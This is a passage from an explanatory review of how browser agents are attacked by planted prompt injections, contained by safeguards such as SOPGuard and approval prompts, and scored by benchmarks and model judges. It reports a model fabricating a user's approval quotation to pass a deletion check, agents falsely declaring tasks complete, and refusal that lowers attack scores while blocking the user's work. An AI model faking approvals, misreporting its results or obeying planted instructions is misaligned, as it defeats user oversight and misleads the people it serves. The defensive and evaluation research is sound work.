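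### Keeping sites apart

An attack that gets past the model and the detector can still fail if the agent can't carry information from one site to another. The browser's same-origin policy doesn't stop an agent from doing this. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers, and in four of them an instruction on one page could make the agent read another site's data.

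Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, proposed a version of the policy for agents in June. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. Their system, SOPGuard, works in three steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the information with that page's origin.
2. When the model writes something based on labelled information, such as a summary, the new text inherits the labels.
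3. When the agent is about to enter text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with the page's origin. If they differ, it pauses the action and asks the user.

Suppose the agent has used the user's card details on the railway's site and then opens a forum where an attacker has planted a comment requesting them. The model may obey, but SOPGuard stops the card number from reaching the forum.

Leaks can also happen without an attacker. If one site's page contains a frame from another site, an agent can move data between the two by summarising everything on screen and typing the summary into the first page. Wang and colleagues tested five browsers and six models and found violations both with and without an attacker. Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, cut the violation rate to zero. It increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79% and made no statistically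 significant difference to task success.

The method can't stop harm within a single site, such as when an instruction in an email makes the agent delete other emails. It also can't stop the agent from passing on a false answer from a page to the user. Many legitimate jobs require moving data between sites. A user who asks the agent to copy a train time from the railway's site into an online calendar would get a warning, and people who see many such warnings may start approving them without thinking.

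### Asking the user and limiting access

Asking for approval before a payment, a deletion or a message gives the user a chance to catch an attack that has worked on the model. Approval takes time and attention, and as Zhong and colleagues found with file access, people turn off prompts that interrupt too much legitimate work. It also works only if the prompt shows what will happen. A request to approve "the purchase" won't reveal that a planted review has made the agent switch sellers.

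The approval has to come directly from the user, not through the model. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use, Fable 5.1 once faced a check that required the user's explicit approval for a deletion. It supplied a quotation that the user had never written, and the check accepted it. Anthropic found models working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. No attacker was involved in this case, but an agent influenced by a hidden instruction could defeat the same kind of check. A button that only the user can press would avoid this.

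Auto mode replaces some prompts with a classifier that judges each action. This interrupts the user less often, but the classifier can make mistakes too, and it may make some decisions the user would have wanted to make.

Limiting the agent's access reduces the damage whether or not anyone notices the attack. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An agent in a separate browser profile, signed in only to the railway's site, can't forward the user's email or open their password manager, but it also can't find the booking reference in their inbox. Limiting file access has the same trade-off, because an agent that can read only one folder can't upload a passport scan stored elsewhere, even when the user wants it to.

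### Solved in the model or contained around it?

The Decoder suggested in a July headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, because no attack on it succeeded in 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Anthropic also wrote in its card for Opus 5 that resistance to injection had improved more than any other area in its safety tests for agents. Within a year, models went from failing in most scenarios to failing in almost none, and the argument that the problem can be solved in the model itself rests on this trend.

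OpenAI was more pessimistic in December 2025, acknowledging that the problem may never be fully solved, according to the same report. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) goes further. It argues that language models fundamentally cannot distinguish data from instructions, so browsers need to isolate what the agent can reach.

The strongest evidence against Trail of Bits's view comes from Gray Swan's harder coding test. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 56.87% of attempts overall, but none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself rather than passing to an older fallback model. Fable 5.1 resisted attacks that worked on its predecessors, whatever the limits of language models in principle. But it answered only the requests that the cyber classifier let through, and these may have contained easier attacks.

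In September's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards, which seems to weaken the claim that the model solved the problem of hidden instructions. The number of successful attacks returned to zero only with auto mode, so some of the protection came from the software around the model. Anthropic relies on both the model and this software, and describes its probes and action classifier as two layers that an attack would have to defeat independently.

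Researchers also keep finding attacks that work. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, shortly before Opus 5 came out, and that one of their targets was Claude for Chrome. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in the risk, and its test covers office work in general, but even one successful attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

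The disagreement is partly about what "solved" means. A user may be satisfied if attacks almost never work, but a security engineer wants a rule that holds however clever the attacker is. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier 1% attack success rate against Claude's browser extension as a meaningful risk, not a solution.

Containment limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from accepting false information. Even Sonnet 5, which rarely made the changes an adaptive attacker wanted, gave the attacker's answer on 40.6% of the answer-only tasks. An agent can falsely report that the cheapest train costs £52 without needing any permission or crossing a boundary between sites. Only the model, or a detector that screens its input, can stop that kind of attack. Preventing theft and unwanted purchases doesn't have to depend on the model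 in this way, and current evidence gives little reason to rely on the model for it.

### Why attack success is only half the score

An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero. Partial refusal can also lower the rate, and it is easy to miss. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to classify pages, it refused to answer for 25% to 30% of them. Weak agents can look safe too, because an agent that can't operate a payment form will fail to complete an attacker's purchase.

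A test should therefore record both whether the agent did the user's task and whether it followed the planted instruction. Each BrowseSafe++ pair includes a task and its expected answer so that testers can check this. Results on the control page show whether the agent can do the task at all, and results on the attack page show whether it still does the task when a planted instruction is present. An agent that stops whenever it notices planted text doesn't carry out the attacker's goal, but it lets anyone who can post a comment on the page block the user's task. This matters because more than half of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant only to disrupt.

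Safeguards also need to be tested for both the attacks they stop and the legitimate work they disrupt. Wang and colleagues measured ordinary task success with and without SOPGuard on three existing benchmarks as well as their own. Anthropic's browser results for auto mode cover only attack success, so they don't show how many legitimate actions the classifier blocked in reaching zero successful attacks.

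## How can an evaluation detect each kind of failure?

Testers can catch a failure only if they look where it leaves evidence. They have six main ways to check a run: read the agent's completion signal, inspect the final page, check the backend state, review a log of events during the run, compare the disk before and after, or use a model judge. Each covers only part of the run, so the same run can pass one check and fail another.

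### One upload, six instruments

Suppose a nurse asks an agent to renew a professional registration. The agent has to upload this year's first-aid certificate to a portal, enter the certificate's number and expiry date, and submit the form before the session times out 15 minutes after login. It enters both values correctly but attaches last year's certificate, which has a similar file name, and presses Submit 20 seconds too late. The server rejects the form, but a faulty script displays "Application received", and the agent reports success.

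| Instrument | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Completion signal | The agent considers the task finished | Both errors |
| Final page | "Application received" and a plausible file name | Both errors |
| Backend state | No submitted application, and an uploaded file that isn't this year's certificate | The reason for the missing application |
| Event log | An upload after 4 minutes, and a rejected submission after 15 minutes 20 seconds | The wrong file, unless the log records its contents or hash |
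| Disk comparison | Both certificates unchanged on the nurse's computer | Everything on the portal |
| Model judge | Probably a success from the last screenshot, or a failure from the server's records | Anything left out of its input |

The backend check gives the right verdict, and the log shows why. The disk comparison adds little here, but it would reveal whether the agent had deleted the certificate after uploading it.

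A backend check can also miss failures that its conditions don't cover. If the agent had submitted in time, a test that looked only for a submitted application would have passed the run despite the wrong certificate. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering desktops, phones and the web, uses programs that open saved documents and read application databases, because a document can look finished on screen while the exported file is wrong. Its score depends only on the state at the end of the run.

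An evaluation needs separate checks for what an agent should leave unchanged. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) compares database records with the expected values on six test websites. Where a task implies that only one thing should change, it also checks that nothing else did.

### A log written by the page

An event log records steps that a check of the final state would miss. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, September 2026) uses six Russian-language mock sites for shopping, books, groceries, rail travel, hotels and documents. When a user or agent does something meaningful, the page records a typed event with a name and a set of values. Choosing a fare, for example, records the fare's name. The 152 tasks use 19 types of event and have 521 conditions in total. A run passes only if the log satisfies every condition for its task, and the benchmark uses no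 model judge.

One task is to buy an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg. Its seven conditions cover the two cities, the date, the train, the fare, the basket and a successful payment. An agent that meets every condition except the fare scores zero, but the tester can see from the log which one it missed.

Emelyanov and colleagues wrote 65 of the tasks by hand. The other 87 are copies of 25 of these, with the same instruction and conditions but a different interface. On the rail site, for example, the agent might have to pick the date from a pop-up calendar, use the browser's own date box or type the date as text. All three record the same event, so the same check works for each. Of the copies, 82 change one setting, which in 12 cases is only the colour scheme. The other 5 change three controls at once.

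Like Yin and colleagues' paired tests, this design could isolate the effect of a single change. But the published results don't separate the originals from the copies, so they don't show whether any control is harder than another. The copies do affect the overall score. Hotel searches make up 45 of the 152 tasks, all derived from 8 originals, so an agent that struggles with the hotel site gets a much lower score.

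Emelyanov and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and harness, once each. The table gives six of them, in percent of tasks.

| Model | Harness | Declared finished | Confirmed by the log | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenManus | 100.0 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenHands | 63.8 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenManus | 100.0 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenHands | 46.1 | 57.2 | 45.4 |
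| Fara-1.5-27B | Its own, screenshots only | 62.5 | 62.5 | 55.3 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Its own, screenshots only | 72.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 |

The largest gap between declared and confirmed success was 41 points, for GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenManus. In OpenHands, the same model declared 97 tasks finished, and 92 of them were confirmed in the log. So a completion signal can be informative, depending on the harness. Crashes may explain some of the apparent restraint in declaring success, because a run that ends in a harness error counts as not declared.

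An agent can also complete more tasks than it reports. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 87 tasks in OpenHands but didn't signal completion on 18 of them. Fara-1.5-27B's reported and actual totals match, but only because its 11 false completions cancel out 11 successes that it never reported. Testers should therefore count the two errors separately instead of publishing only the difference between the totals.

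The conditions ignore the order of events, so they can't check whether an agent saved a copy before deleting the original. Any matching event satisfies most of them, so an agent that paid twice would apparently pass, even though the log would contain both payments. Conditions on quantities are stricter, because the last value counts. The page itself records the events, so if the server silently dropped a request, the log might still show a submission. A backend check would catch the dropped request.

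### When a test needs a model judge

Some tasks have too many acceptable results for a fixed check to cover. In one WebArena-Pro task, the agent must send Mike a message recommending a rock song for someone going through a breakup. A program can confirm that Mike received a message, but a person or a model has to judge whether the song is suitable. Testers also usually rely on human or model judges on live sites, where they can't read the server's records or add event logs.

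Kerboua and colleagues use a judge only where simpler checks don't settle the matter. People wrote the criteria for each task, and a criterion fails automatically if it depends on one that has failed. If the expected result is exact, a program alone decides. Otherwise, up to three graders take turns:

1. A program looks for the result in the server's records or for required words in the answer.
2. Another program looks for patterns in the addresses the agent visited and the actions it took.
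3. A model judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, reads the run.

The criterion passes as soon as one grader accepts it. This lets correct solutions pass even if the programs weren't written to recognize them, but it also gives a wrong result up to three chances to pass.

Kerboua and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 300 runs by six models. It agreed with the labels on 89.5% of criteria overall, ranging from 83.1% for runs by two of the models to 96.9% for runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two costlier judges did about as well, at 90.5% and 90.6%.

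These figures apply to single criteria, and the tasks in this check had about 2.6 criteria on average. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on only about 75% of tasks. The effect on the published scores should be smaller because programs check some of the criteria. But neither of the top-scoring models, GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, was among the six models in this check, so the judge's accuracy on their runs is unknown.

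### How judges err

A judge can pass a failed run or fail a successful one. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured both errors on runs by Fara-7B, the predecessor of Fara-1.5. They used 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 Online-Mind2Web runs labelled by outside annotators. The table shows each judge's error rates in percent.

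| Judge | Failures passed, own labels | Successes failed, own labels | Failures passed, outside labels | Successes failed, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

Rosset and colleagues' judge, the Universal Verifier, writes its criteria from the task alone, before reading the run, so the agent's behaviour can't shape them. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run. It scores the actions first without the screenshots and then with them, which exposes claims that the screenshots don't support. It also checks separately for side effects that the user didn't request.

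A better model explains only part of the improvement. When Rosset and colleagues switched WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2, the share of failures it passed in their own set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it failed rose from 24% to 44%. They also developed the Universal Verifier on that set, so the 8% of failures it passed on the outside labels is a fairer estimate of its error rate than the 1% it passed on their own set.

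The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's score. On 594 WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave Fara-7B 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. Fara-1.5-27B's 72.3% on Online-Mind2Web comes from WebJudge, so it is probably too high.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges on commercial transaction agents, argues that testers should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality. If a judge passes a share $f$ of failures and fails a share $m$ of successes, an observed pass rate $r$ implies a true rate of

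$$p=\frac{r-f}{1-f-m}.$$

If the Universal Verifier has a false positive rate of 8% and a false negative rate of 31%, an observed success rate of 40% would correspond to a true rate of about 52%. This correction works only if the error rates were measured on runs similar to the ones being scored. Applying WebJudge's error rates from the outside labels to Fara-7B's 32.2% on the full benchmark gives a negative success rate, so the labelled runs can't have been typical of that benchmark.

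*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes three common reasons a judge passes a failed run: the screen resembles the right one, the agent did only part of the task, or the judge overlooks a condition such as "cheapest". GPT-5 mini passed 23.3% of failed runs by its own model family and 8.7% of those by other agents. Its own family's runs were probably harder to judge, rather than favoured, because other judges showed nearly the same gap.

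The information the judge receives may matter more. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs from a simulated support desk. Given only the request and the final reply, a small model flagged 34% to 76% of four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the original runs equally often, so its flags were no better than guesses. When told to check each step, the model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

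Failures in real runs are harder to detect than planted faults. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges tried to tell false successes from true ones on a customer-service benchmark. None scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though some had the full specification of the correct result.

Letting the judge inspect the application itself can help it catch failed runs. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, a judge that used screenshots passed 27.9% of failed runs. The system in *VeriCUA* (2026), which explores the application before writing its checks, passed 13.9%, although it reached no decision on 22% of runs.

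### Fara-1.5's three verifiers

Awadallah and colleagues used three verifiers to decide which practice runs were good enough to train Fara-1.5. Each run had to pass all three, which checked that the agent had done the task, hadn't wasted steps, and had consulted the user where it should.

On sandboxed sites, the first verifier copies the database before and after the run and lists every row that differs. Its judge then decides whether these are exactly the changes the task called for. This is easier than inferring the changes from screenshots, and Awadallah and colleagues found the resulting labels more reliable than those from the Universal Verifier, which they had to use on live sites.

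The Universal Verifier gives separate scores for process and outcome. In one run, Fara-1.5-9B had to list five chemistry jobs in Madison, Wisconsin. It searched sensibly and scored 0.94 out of 1 for process, but one of the jobs was in Verona, a different town, so it failed on outcome. A run can also score well for process when a CAPTCHA stops it from completing the task.

Awadallah and colleagues also had a model label the errors in each run. The table lists their six error categories and the share of Online-Mind2Web runs containing each. The shares appear to be calculated only from runs with at least one error, and a run can have several errors.

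| Category | Example | Fara-1.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The wrong product, or a value that breaks a condition | 29.4% | 18.1% |
| Hallucination | A claim that the screenshots contradict or don't support | 52.2% | 24.7% |
| Execution and strategy | Stopping before all parts are done | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Critical point | Submitting without permission | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Side effect | An unrequested purchase or subscription | 0.0% | 0.1% |
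| Tool interaction | A click that misses its target | 32.2% | 34.8% |

The figures for side effects are tiny, while overreach was far more common in Yin and colleagues' benchmark. The tasks differ, and many on Online-Mind2Web only involve finding information. But a judge that works from screenshots can't detect a change to a record that the agent never displayed.

### Matching the instrument to the failure

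| Failure | Trace | Caught by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale click | The element clicked differs from the one in the agent's last capture | A timed event log compared with the captures | A final-state check, if the agent later recovers |
| Duplicate submission | Two accepted requests or two records | A count of events or records | A check that one correct record exists |
| Wrong field | The right value stored under the wrong heading | A field-by-field comparison of the stored record | A log that records only that the agent submitted the form |
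| Wrong file | The contents at the destination differ from the original | A comparison of the two files | The file name on the page |
| Obeyed hidden instruction | An action or answer that serves the attacker | Invariants and an event log for actions; matched attack and control pages for answers | A check of the user's task alone |
| False completion | A completion signal with a required change missing | Backend state compared with the signal | A judge that reads only the final reply |

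A timed log requires a harness that saves both what the model received and what happened on the page. Without the last capture the model received before a click, a tester can't tell whether the click went wrong because the page had since changed or because the model aimed badly.

### Frozen sites and live sites

A self-hosted site lets testers start each run from the same state. Kerboua and colleagues reset every application before each task. The older WebArena benchmark carries changes over from one task to the next, so an agent's mistake can spoil a later task.

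Live sites include the bot checks, real payment systems and changing content that mock sites leave out, but it is harder to score agents fairly on them. For their live tests, Awadallah and colleagues updated tasks with expired dates and reran those that a site had blocked. This is reasonable for measuring the agent's skill, but a user would still have run into the block.

Replicas of websites seem to capture much of what matters about the real sites. When Awadallah and colleagues added practice runs on copies of four websites to a model's training, its success rate on the live originals rose from 73.4% to 83.4%. This shows that skills learned on replicas carry over to the real sites, but it doesn't show that a model's score on a replica predicts its score on the real site.

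### Pages that wait, and tests that run once

Many test pages stay the same while the model computes, so they can't reveal stale clicks or missed deadlines. If the certificate portal stopped its clock while the agent was thinking, the session might never expire. Chen and Wang's Paused and Live conditions show how much pausing can affect results.

Results in seconds also depend on the speed of the computer. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, suggest counting opportunities instead. If an agent has $R$ chances to act before a control disappears and acts correctly on chance $r$, its slack is

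$$S=\frac{R-r+1}{R},$$

with zero for a miss. An agent that enters a code on the fourth of five chances scores 0.4. Real deadlines still matter to users, so they recommend reporting success at stated time limits as well.

Chance can noticeably affect a score when each task is run only once. With 152 tasks, a score near 60% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain WebPageBench's 41-point gap but could explain many of its smaller differences. Awadallah and colleagues averaged three runs of each Online-Mind2Web task, and Fara-1.5-27B's score had a margin of error of 3.8 points either way.

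An average score also doesn't show how repeatable the results are. A score of 67% could mean that the agent always passes the same two thirds of the tasks, or that it passes every task two times in three. The difference matters to someone who sends the same request every week, so testers should publish the result of each attempt.

### When the test is at fault

Some recorded failures are mistakes in the test. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, using two models and two groups of people. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had succeeded but the checker rejected its result, and in 4.7% the task was impossible or broken.

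The rate of benchmark errors varied with the kind of check. WebArena's checkers wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, including one in which the agent had correctly listed the five books requested. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, CAPTCHAs and dead search engines broke 5 of 23 tasks. WorkArena checks database records and had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

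The samples are small, and Dong and colleagues reviewed only recorded failures, so the audit doesn't show how many passes were wrong. It does show that keeping screenshots is useful, because the two models found 14 and 10 wrongly rejected successes with them and only 8 and 6 without them.

A faulty test can reward the wrong behaviour. The original verifier for WebTailBench, Awadallah and colleagues' benchmark, penalised agents for stopping at a customer-details page, even when continuing would have meant inventing personal information. The revised verifier counts stopping there as a success.

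Dong and colleagues recommend testing a checker on both valid and invalid results before release. For the certificate task, the checker should accept the right file with the expiry date in any format the portal allows, and reject last year's certificate, a late submission or a second application.
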